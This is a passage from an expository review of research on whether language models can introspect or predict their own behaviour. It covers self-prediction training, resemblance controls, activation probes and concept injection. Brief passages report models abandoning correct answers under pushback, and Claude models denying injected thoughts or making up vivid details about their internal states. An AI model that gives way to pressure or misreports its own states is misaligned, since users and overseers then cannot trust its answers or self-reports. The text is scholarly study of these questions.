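The researchers took 1,000 held-out prompts and sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each, at a temperature of 1. They then sorted the properties into equal-sized bins by how often the model's real answers had them. For B bins, the calibration error is

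MAD = (1/B) Σ |p_b − q_b|, summed over b from 1 to B.

Here p_b is the average probability of the property in the model's real answers within bin b, and q_b is the average probability that the predictions gave it. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is zero for perfect calibration, and a MAD of 20 means that predictions were typically off by 20 percentage points. Averaging within a bin lets an overestimate on one prompt cancel an underestimate on another, so a low MAD doesn't guarantee good predictions on individual prompts.

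Llama's error in predicting the second letter of the animals it names was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. GPT-4o's error after training to predict Llama was 21.3, only slightly lower than Llama's before training. The table gives the errors for four properties and both target models.

| Target and property | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
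| Llama, first word | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama, second character | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama, stance in value scenarios | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, choice among options | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o, first word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o, stance in value scenarios | 6.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o, choice among options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 |

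GPT-4o was better calibrated about itself than the other model was on every property. Llama had a large advantage on words and letters, but it did worse than the other model at predicting its own stance in the value scenarios. Its advantage on choices among options was small, and its error was barely lower than before training.

Where self-prediction does win, the examples explain the result less easily than they explain the accuracy scores. Both models had seen only Llama's most likely answers, so the examples didn't show either model that Llama answers "bear" three times in ten. Llama could have got that information from its own scores for possible next tokens, which contain the whole distribution, whereas GPT-4o's scores reflect what GPT-4o would say.

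### Predicting behaviour that has changed

Binder and colleagues next changed a model's behaviour without telling it. They took a GPT-4o already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions paired with answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the questions were about the model itself. The new training changed GPT-4o's answers to many other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to held-out prompts whose answers had changed.

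The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The gap was largest for the value scenarios (76.0% against 24.0%) and for choices among options (66.4% against 33.6%). These two properties have only two possible values, so when the answer had changed, every prediction matched either the old behaviour or the new, and random guessing would have matched each half the time. A check that equalised the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer before and after the change gave nearly the same averages, 36.3% and 21.3%.

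This is hard to explain by memorised facts. If self-prediction training had only stored facts about GPT-4o, such as which animals it tends to name, the model would have kept predicting its old behaviour, because the second round of training contained only plain questions and answers and would not have changed those facts. If the model instead predicts its behaviour by running the same computation that produces its answers, changing the weights would change both its answers and its predictions.

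A subtler explanation is that the model learned a new fact from the second round, perhaps that it now answers in a different style, and applied it to the hypothetical questions. Binder and colleagues reply that 1,000 examples do not determine how a model will behave on other prompts, so another model trained on them would probably have changed in a different way. They did not test this by training another model, and they call the experiment indirect evidence.

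The result also varied between models. GPT-4 resembled GPT-4o, predicting its new behaviour 33.6% of the time and its old behaviour 12.2%. Llama was less consistent. It predicted its new behaviour more often overall, by 30.4% to 19.5%, but on choices among options it still predicted its old behaviour 69.6% of the time. When the researchers used many more than 1,000 examples to change a model's behaviour, the model began to lose its ability to predict itself, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss.

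### Self-simulation as the mechanism

Binder and colleagues propose that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. In their example, a model is asked what the second character of its response would be if it were prompted to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". Its lower layers would compute the word it would have written, "Fuji", and later layers would compute that word's second letter, "u". The model would do both steps in one pass, without writing out "Fuji" first.

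Simulation would explain the main results. To predict Llama's answer to a new prompt, Llama can run its own computation, whereas GPT-4o can only run GPT-4o's and correct for differences it learned in training. Simulation would also give the model the probabilities of its less likely answers, which would explain its good calibration, and would reflect any change in its weights.

This explanation also implies that a model should be more likely to fail at predicting properties that lie further into its answer. To know the third word in advance, it would have to choose the first and second words internally, then the third, all in a single pass before writing anything.

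Accuracy falls for later characters and words, as expected if the models simulate their own output. GPT-4o correctly predicted its first character 58.4% of the time, its second 49.3% and its third 38.7%. It correctly predicted its first word 61.6% of the time, its second 15.1% and its third 8.6%. The other three models showed the same pattern. The drop is not decisive evidence for simulation, because later words in a sentence vary more than the first and would be harder to predict by any method.

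Properties of whole texts were even harder to predict. Binder and colleagues asked models to name the main character of a 500-word detective story they would write, to say how many words they would use to explain photosynthesis, and to predict whether a film review they would write would be favourable. Most models did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers left these properties out of the main comparison because they could not measure an advantage where no model could predict at all. The headline figures therefore cover only short answers, and whether a model predicts its own longer answers better than another model can remains untested.

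All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers did not trace the computation inside a model to see whether "Fuji" appears before "u". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but notes that such results do not show explicit awareness of how the model is processing them. A model that predicts its behaviour by simulating itself would not need that awareness, just as a person can find out whether she can touch her toes by trying, without learning anything about her hamstrings.

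### Yielding to pressure and other tendencies

A model's ability to predict the second letter of its answer is of little use in dealing with others. Knowing whether the model gives way when someone contradicts it would be more useful, since users often ask "Are you sure?" and models often respond by changing a correct answer.

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict this property in their earlier experiments, and most models again did no better than guessing the most common answer. They therefore left it out of the comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction, as they had with the properties of whole texts.

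The researchers also tested whether training on the standard properties alone would help GPT-4o predict whether a user's suggestion would sway it, whether it would change its mind after "Are you sure?", and whether its answer to a question would be correct. After that training, it scored between 47% and 55% on all three, about what guessing would give. So did an untrained GPT-4o and a GPT-4o trained on similar tasks without learning about itself. The training also didn't help a model coordinate with copies of itself. It did raise the score from 0.26 to 0.41 on one part of a published test of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation, but in that part a model has to predict its next tokens, which is almost the same as the training task.

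Newer models show the same contrast between single answers and general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the self-prediction training on four models with 30,000 examples. They also measured how often each model behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback in each academic subject, and asked it to estimate those rates. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

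| Model | Commonest-answer baseline | Accuracy on single answers, before and after training | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Training made every model much better at predicting its individual answers, but not much better at describing how it generally behaves. Gemma and DeepSeek were already well above the baseline before training, unlike most of the 2024 models. Blandfort and Pawar did not train other models on the same examples for comparison, so this experiment shows that newer models can learn to predict their own answers, but not that this skill depends on privileged access.

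The gap between the two skills is a problem for the inner-eye argument. The self-knowledge Ruth needs, and could apply to Tom, is about how she behaves on many evenings, such as that she gets short-tempered when she hasn't eaten. She does not need to know the next word she would say.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, they suggest, its activations already contain the answer it is about to give, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the output. A tendency across many situations exists only in the weights, so a self-report about it has nothing in the activations to draw on. Fine-tuning can then teach the model only a stored fact about its tendencies, which helps with the situations in the training examples and few others. To test whether models can simulate themselves but do not do so unprompted, they propose having a model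 write out its answer to a question before it predicts how it tends to behave, and checking whether its prediction improves.

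## Whether the advantage comes from self-access, resemblance or cues in the input

In Binder and colleagues' experiments, each model predicted its own answers better than another model did. Perhaps each has some access to itself that the other lacks, but there are two simpler explanations. One is resemblance. If a model predicts every target by working out what it would do itself, it will do best on itself, because no other target behaves as much like it. The other is that the question contains cues to the answer, which any reader could use.

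Suppose Ruth correctly predicts at seven o'clock that she will want supper by eight. She may have predicted this because she felt hungry, but an identical twin with the same habits, or a lodger who had noticed her untouched lunch, might have made the same prediction.

### How resemblance can look like self-knowledge

An invented example shows how resemblance alone could produce the pattern. Suppose model A predicts the answers of four targets: an unrelated model, a model from its own family, a near-copy that differs from A only in the random numbers that started its training, and A itself. It uses the same method for all four, which is to work out its own answer and report that, with some slips. When the target's answer is the same as A's, the prediction is right 70% of the time. When it is different, the prediction is right 20% of the time, by luck. If s is the share of questions on which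 A and the target agree, then

accuracy = 0.7s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.5s.

| Target (invented figures) | Agreement with A | A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 40% | 40% |
| Same family | 70% | 55% |
| Near-copy | 96% | 68% |
| A itself | 100% | 70% |

A scores 70% when predicting itself and 40% when predicting the unrelated model. If the unrelated model used the same method to predict A, it would also score 40%, so each would seem to have special knowledge of itself, as Llama and GPT-4o did. But A predicts its near-copy almost as well as it predicts itself, and all four results lie on one straight line. If A had scored 85% on itself, that result would have been 15 points above the line, and resemblance could not have explained the excess.

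### A test on knowledge of language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for an excess of this kind. All three also worked on the temperature experiments, which they published separately. They chose language because researchers can measure what a model knows about it without asking the model. Take a pair of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model assigns each one a probability, and the difference shows which it prefers and how strongly:

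ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers also asked the model which was the better English sentence, 1 or 2, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two replies. They averaged over both orders of presentation to cancel out any bias toward option 1. This gave a second measure of preference, ΔMeta. They used eight wordings of the question, some of them about one sentence at a time.

If a model uses its own probabilities when it gives a verdict, its ΔMeta should rise and fall with its ΔDirect across sentence pairs. Song and colleagues correlated each model's ΔMeta with its own ΔDirect and with that of every other model. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random starting point, like the near-copy in the invented example. The researchers did no fine-tuning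 because they wanted to know whether introspection emerges without training for it.

They measured resemblance in two ways. One was a ranking by kinship, from the model itself, through near-copies, versions with and without post-training, and members of the same family, to unrelated models. The other was the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores, which doesn't depend on asking the models anything. In simplified form, the test fits the equation

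r(Meta_A, Direct_B) = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · [A = B],

where the last bracket is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If c is positive, a model's verdicts match its own probabilities better than resemblance predicts. In the invented example, c is zero.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences from a standard grammar test and examples in a linguistics journal. The main analysis kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model judges alike can't be used to test for self-knowledge. The models' verdicts were usually correct, so the models could do the task. But their verdicts and probabilities agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

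A model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than those of near-copies or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, correlations were about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family and for unrelated pairs than for a model paired with itself, which is slightly against self-access. The result was the same among the largest models.

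In the second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. The texts were 1,000 items each of Wikipedia sentences, recent news, grammatical nonsense and strings of random words. On real text, all the models tend towards the right answer and so tend to agree with each other, which makes any self-knowledge hard to detect. Nonsense has no right answer, so agreement between a model's verdicts and its own probabilities could not come from both being correct. On all four kinds of text, similarity between models predicted how well verdicts correlated with probabilities, and a model's verdicts had no extra correlation with its own probabilities.

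The study improves on the cross-prediction experiments by including models that are nearly the same as the one under test. But correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, so a small same-model effect would be hard to see. The questions were also about English, not about the model, so even a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would have good reason to ignore them if it had a better source of information about English. The larger models may well have had one, since those with 70 billion weights or more were more accurate when asked for a verdict than when the researchers compared their probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore show that models don't rely on privileged access when they judge language, but not that a model would fail if asked directly which sentence it was more likely to write. They acknowledge that another setting,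 such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive result.

### Resemblance and self-simulation

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained the models to predict themselves and did not control for resemblance. Binder and colleagues' other results do not rule out resemblance. When they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old. A model that predicts by working out its own answer would show the same shift, because after fine-tuning it resembles its new self more than its old one. Resemblance could also explain GPT-4o's knowledge of how often it gives its less likely answers, because a near-copy would have nearly the same spread of answers and should predict GPT-4o's spread nearly as well.

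Resemblance and self-simulation are therefore compatible, because how well self-simulation works on a target depends on how closely the target resembles the model. Under the resemblance explanation, however, the model has no further source of information that works only for itself.

Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection to experiments that train models to describe their own activations. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), among others, report in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model explains its internal workings better than another model can. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how the models are built. A model's layers already work with activations in its own format, whereas another model first has to learn to translate them. The advantage is real, but the other model's difficulty with the format is no evidence that the first model can observe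 its own internal states.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

Cross-prediction controls well for cues in the input. Both models read the same question, so any cue is available to both, and a difference in skill at using cues could not explain why each model is the better predictor of itself. Experiments without a second model lack this control.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to report a quantity computed from its activations. Singh and colleagues, who reproduced the procedure, describe it as follows. The researchers run a model on short first-person statements about everyday conduct, each labeled for whether the act is wrong. For example, "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" is labeled wrong, and the same sentence with "loved" is labeled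 not wrong. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations. They then use the probe to score new statements and divide the scores into a high group and a low group.

These groups become the labels for a new task. The model reads a list of labeled statements and has to label one more, without being told what the labels mean. In another version, the researchers ignore right and wrong and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, then score each statement by its position along one of them. Ji-An and colleagues found that models could learn such labels, and took this as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

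A label computed from a model's activations may still be easy to guess from the text, because the activations depend on the text. A reader with no access to the model could notice that one group of labelled examples is about unkind acts and label the next statement correctly.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. For the version with moral labels, they shuffled the labels at random before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, and a model that could inspect its activations could in principle report where they lay along it. But the direction no longer matched anything a reader would recognise in the statements. The models' accuracy fell from well above chance with the original labels to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

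The failure on shuffled labels could simply be due to too few examples. A model's activations at one position consist of thousands of numbers, and the task gave at most 499 examples, which is too few to identify an arbitrary direction even with access to every number. After a reviewer raised this problem, Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with enough examples, using a version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts much longer prompts. Accuracy was again high for the original labels and low for the shuffled ones.

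For the version with principal components, they trained classifiers that had access only to the input. A language model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. For each statement, the classifiers received the average of its tokens' embeddings, taken before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples as the models, from 100 to 400, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well.

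This second control is stronger evidence. The shuffled labels show that models fail when the text contains no useful cues, but models might be able to monitor some of their states even if they can't monitor an arbitrary one. The input-only classifiers show that the success Ji-An and colleagues reported did not require monitoring. The classifiers do not show how the models succeeded, since a model could inspect its activations even when reading the text would have been enough.

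Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations towards one label or the other, and the models succeeded to some extent. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could do this through what it writes. If a label corresponds to unkindness, for example, writing something unkind will shift the activations towards that label, so the model needs only its ordinary control over its output.

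### Which of two beliefs wins

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate internal quantity. They studied prompts that contradict something the model has learned. In one example, they told the model that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked, although the model's training should have taught it that he worked in Paris.

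They call their measure belief dominance. As the model writes its reply, they record its activations at every layer and every token. They then insert each recorded activation into a separate prompt that begins to tell the reader about some unnamed thing, and see what the model goes on to write about. If it mentions Paris, that activation counts towards Paris. For a reply g that is |g| tokens long, in a model with L layers, the dominance of a belief b is

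BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ ψ(i, l, b), summed over every token i and layer l,

where ψ is 1 if the inserted activation led the model to mention b and 0 if it did not. A belief that turned up everywhere would score 1. The researchers sorted the scores into three groups, and the model had to learn from examples which group each case belonged to. They took its success as a sign that it could monitor its own beliefs.

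Singh and colleagues gave one classifier only the embeddings of the question's subject and the planted answer, such as France and Rome. They gave another only the embeddings of the true and planted answers, such as Paris and Rome. Neither received the prompt or any sign that it contained a falsehood. The table compares their accuracy with that of the models. Choosing among the three groups at random would be right a third of the time.

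| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true belief | Llama 3 70B, planted belief | Gemma 3 27B, true belief | Gemma 3 27B, planted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from examples | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier: subject and planted answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier: true and planted answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers matched or beat the models in every case, though some differences are within the variation between runs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common a name is, because other research has linked a fact's frequency in training to how easily a model recalls it and how readily it abandons it.

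This comparison is less even than the one with Ji-An and colleagues' task, because the models had 30 examples to learn from and each classifier had 450. The classifiers' success shows that the names carry enough information to do the task, but not whether a classifier with 30 examples would have done as well as the models. The study also included an intervention that raised both a planted belief's dominance and the model's report of it. Singh and colleagues think this shows only that the altered activations influenced the answer, which would happen whether or not the model was monitoring them.

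The critics do not claim that every experiment of this type must fail, and their results do not imply it. An improved version would need labels that vary with the model's state but cannot be inferred from the text.

### New evidence for an advantage

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, returned to cross-prediction with a wider set of tasks and no fine-tuning. The π stands for a model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its next words. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

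- In the word task, the model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to an open-ended question.
- In the dilemma task, it predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning at length.
- In the reconstruction task, it reads one of its own answers and picks out which of several similar prompts produced it.
- In the clue task, modelled on the party game Heads Up, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

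The models could not write out their reasoning before predicting. Naphade and colleagues compared each model's score at predicting itself with the other models' average score at predicting it. The models generally predicted themselves better, and a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). Even Qwen3 235B, which had a much lower self-prediction score than the rest, predicted itself better than the others predicted it. They conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

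This shows that an advantage can exist without special training. It does not separate self-access from resemblance, and the researchers' choice of items made resemblance matter more. To prevent models from succeeding with memorised or conventional answers, they favoured questions that different models answer differently. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept only the 196 on which three models disagreed sharply. In the invented example, this is like choosing questions on which the unrelated model agrees with A 20% of the time instead of 40%. A's agreement with itself stays at 100%, so its apparent advantage grows without any change in what it knows.

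The comparison group also included related models, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini from one family and three versions of Google's Gemini from another. If resemblance explains the result, GPT-4o mini should predict GPT-4o better than a Gemini model does, but an average over all the other models would not show this.

The clue game could not show much, because every model scored above 90%, which left little room for one to do better than another. Each model's clues were probably good enough for any reader.

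On the dilemma task, Naphade and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning, its predictions of those choices, and the quick choices it made when asked directly. They measured how much two sets differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the probabilities p and q are identical. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the quick choices were, so GPT-5.2 wasn't just reporting its first reaction.

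The model may still not have been using knowledge of itself. A prompt that mentions careful reasoning could lead it to treat the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3 32B, fits this reading. When Qwen3 32B predicted its later choice, one of its layers drew more evenly on the text of the dilemma, and this accounted for about 24% of the shift in its answer at that layer. The researchers suggest that drawing on the text more evenly makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. That would improve its predictions of any careful reasoner, not only of itself.

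Naphade and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. When they then asked the model what its first word would be, it could often name the assigned word, although its training had included no questions about itself. An outsider could not guess a random word, but another model trained on the same 500 examples would have learned the same words, so the result would fail Binder and colleagues' test. Naphade and colleagues describe what the model learned as an association between a question and its answer, which carries over when someone asks about the answer.

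### New evidence against a consistent advantage

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models on nine tasks about themselves. Most concern how a model's behaviour would vary: whether a change to the prompt would alter its answer, how often, which part of a prompt matters most, or how likely the model is to be right. They found the correct answers by running the model repeatedly on the original and changed prompts. They call success on these tasks "self-modelling" and do not assume it requires introspection.

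Zeng and colleagues also use a baseline that relies only on the overall frequencies, and subtract its score from the model's. The resulting skill score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 indicates no knowledge of the particular case. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would not change, even though they could write out some reasoning before predicting, which neither Binder and colleagues nor Naphade and colleagues had allowed.

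The researchers then trained three smaller models on such questions, with rewards for correct predictions. Average skill rose from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3 8B, and from 0.080 to 0.127 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. For Llama and GPT-OSS, more than half of the gain in raw score came from answering in a readable format more often, not from better predictions.

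To test whether the skill depended on self-access, researchers took models trained to estimate how often a change would alter an answer and had them predict each other's behaviour. With Llama and Qwen, the predictor's ability mattered more than whether it was predicting itself, and Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But with Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen scored 0.129 and GPT-OSS scored 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS scored 0.125 and Qwen scored 0.085.

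Zeng and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent own-model advantage. They note that Llama began with much less skill than Qwen, which makes that pair hard to interpret. Qwen and GPT-OSS started closer together, so their comparison is fairer. The results are compatible with a modest advantage that a large difference in ability can outweigh. However, they come from two pairs of small models, and any advantage could again be due to resemblance.

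### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that compare a model with other models differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the model predicts or judges | Trained for the task? | Comparison with near-copies? | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its short answer | Yes | No | Yes, in most comparisons |
| Song and colleagues | Grammar and the next word, set against its own probabilities | No | Yes | No |
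| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices, prompts and clues | No | No | Yes, on average |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often a change alters its answer | Yes | No | In one pair of two |

Differences between the models cannot fully explain why the studies disagree, because Binder and colleagues and Song and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 70B and got opposite results. Training cannot fully explain it either, because Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without it.

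The advantage depends largely on the task. It is clearest when a model can predict an answer by producing it internally, as it can for the second letter of a word. Estimating how often an added sentence would change an answer is harder, because the model would have to simulate many runs on two prompts. If it can't, it has to rely on general knowledge of what sways language models, and another, more capable model may have more of that knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* also found no advantage when it asked models about changes to a prompt. For grammar, models can answer from what they have learned about English, so they may not use their own probabilities at all.

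The controls fit the resemblance explanation, since the only study with near-copies found no advantage. But that study also asked the least direct questions about the model itself, so its result could be due to the task. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with a near-copy as the outsider could separate these explanations. Two versions of a model that differ only in their random starting point would both train on the first one's answers and then predict how it answers new questions. If the first version still predicted clearly better on questions where their answers differ, by more than their overall similarity predicts, resemblance alone would not explain the advantage. None of the four studies did this.

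On current evidence, models trained to predict their own short answers do so better than other models can, and resemblance is enough to explain this advantage. The experiments on labels made from activations give little support to any form of privileged access, because the text alone was enough to match the models' performance.

### What an advantage from resemblance would mean for the inner eye

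Whether such an advantage counts as privileged access depends on which outsider is used for comparison. Ruth can predict herself better than the lodger can, because he has no mind like hers to consult, but her twin may predict her as well as she does. Comparing a model with near-copies of itself tests whether it has a separate faculty directed at itself, as Humphrey's picture of an internal sense organ suggests. If resemblance fully explains the advantage, the model has no such faculty, only the ability to respond to situations and use its responses as predictions.

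That ability could still help a model predict others, as Humphrey proposed, since the method isn't limited to the model's own future. It should therefore work almost as well on a near-copy, less well on a related model, and worse still on a model from another developer. Song and colleagues found a weak trend of this kind in the grammar experiment. A model's judgments tended to match the probabilities of similar models better, although most of that trend came from the contrast with very dissimilar ones.

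If the advantage comes from cues in the input, resemblance between models should give no special benefit. For example, if a model uses only a person's fame to judge that its belief about them is hard to dislodge, it can judge the same of any other model that has read about that person. Its accuracy would then depend on how well the cue works for each target. Because it relies on general knowledge, its errors should lean towards what most agents do, whereas a model that projects its own answers onto others should err towards what it would have done itself.

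Resemblance also limits the gain. Suppose an observer with only a record of a target's past answers can predict its next answer correctly half the time. In the invented example, A's accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5s, so A beats this observer only when the target agrees with A on more than 60% of questions. The unrelated model agrees with A on 40%, so A would predict it better from the observer's records than from its own answers.

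## Planting a concept inside a model and asking whether it notices

The experiments on labels made from a model's activations revealed little about privileged access, because a reader could infer the labels from the text. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing the activations without changing the text, then asking the model whether it detects anything. She can check the answer because she knows what she changed, and someone who reads only the conversation has no evidence of the change.

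Suppose a doctor gives Ruth an injection every evening for a month. On half the evenings it contains a hormone that makes people hungry, and on the other half it contains salt water. Each time he asks whether she feels anything, without telling her which she received. If she says yes on the hormone evenings and no on the others, her answers must depend on the state of her body, because she could not have used the time or the smell of cooking to work out which injection she had received.

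### Making a concept vector and adding it

Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey calls this method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It relies on an earlier finding that adding a suitable pattern of numbers to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write about a particular concept.

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply began. He did the same with other words and subtracted their average:

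v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(w) over the other words w.

Here a(w) is the list of activations for the word w. The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to bread. To inject the concept, he added this vector to the activations h at the same layer while the model worked on a different text:

h′ = h + α · v(bread).

α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the word "bread" gave (2, 7, 1) while other words averaged (2, 3, 1). The vector would be (0, 4, 0), and injecting it with α = 2 would add 8 to the second activation and leave the others unchanged.

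For a few demonstrations, Lindsey compared two prompts that differed in one respect. He made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When he injected it into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected pattern that it connected with loudness or shouting.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he injected nothing. He tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, with 50 randomly chosen words such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". Another Claude model graded the replies. He finished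 before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results cover only models from mid-2025 and earlier.

### Four criteria for a report

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. Two of them are accuracy, which means that the description is true, and grounding, which means that the description would have been different if the state had been different. GPT-4o's statement "I am GPT-4o", for example, is accurate but not grounded.

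Internality means that this dependence runs inside the model and not through its own output. Suppose an injection leads a model to write three sentences about the sea, and the model then reports that something has put the sea into its thoughts. Anyone who read those sentences could conclude the same. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept.

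The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is close to the second-order condition of Singh and colleagues. The model has to register something about its state before describing it. Lindsey gives a hypothetical failure in which an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the push has made that the most likely next word.

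Lindsey reduced this problem by asking whether the model detected an injected thought at all. Pushing the model towards "love" makes it likely to say "love", but does not obviously make it likely to answer "yes", so the model seems to need a further step. He treats this as indirect evidence and says he did not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

### What the Claude models detected

At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released models claimed a detection in 100 control trials. They could still raise occasional false alarms, since a model with a 3% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials. But a 3% rate could not explain a 20% success rate, especially since success also required naming the right concept.

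The 20% is a best case, because Lindsey searched many combinations of layer and strength for the one that worked best. For Opus 4.1, the best combination was a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2, though a strength of 4 worked about as well. Success dropped sharply at other layers.

At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated its output. After an injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and after an injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust. In other trials, it denied detecting anything even though the concept clearly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". With an injection at a later layer, it first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle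 of a sentence about its mental state, and only then changed its answer. This reply fails the test of internality because the model could have inferred the injection from the out-of-place word it had just written.

Even the successful replies included details that Lindsey could not check. When he injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations, with Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. He could check the reported concept against the one he had injected, but he could not tell whether anything in the model corresponded to the suddenness or the vividness. He thinks the model may have made up such details.

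An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The injection might also make the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming a detection would let it do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model write about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

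Some results suggest that the model detects disturbances whether or not they mean anything. Vectors of random numbers led it to claim a detection in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be larger than the concept vectors. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at a strength of 4, even though the opposite of "bread" has no obvious meaning. In these trials the model claimed to detect thoughts about things such as water, home or Pennsylvania, and Lindsey suspects that it invented them.

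Detection also depended on the prompt, which told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and in 42% of 50 trials with one. Only two of those 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

Apart from the strong results for Opus 4 and 4.1, more capable models did not consistently do better. Models without post-training raised so many false alarms that none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted the false alarms. Some part of post-training therefore seems to matter, but the Claude models differ in too many ways to show which part.

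### Telling thoughts from text, and intended words from accidents

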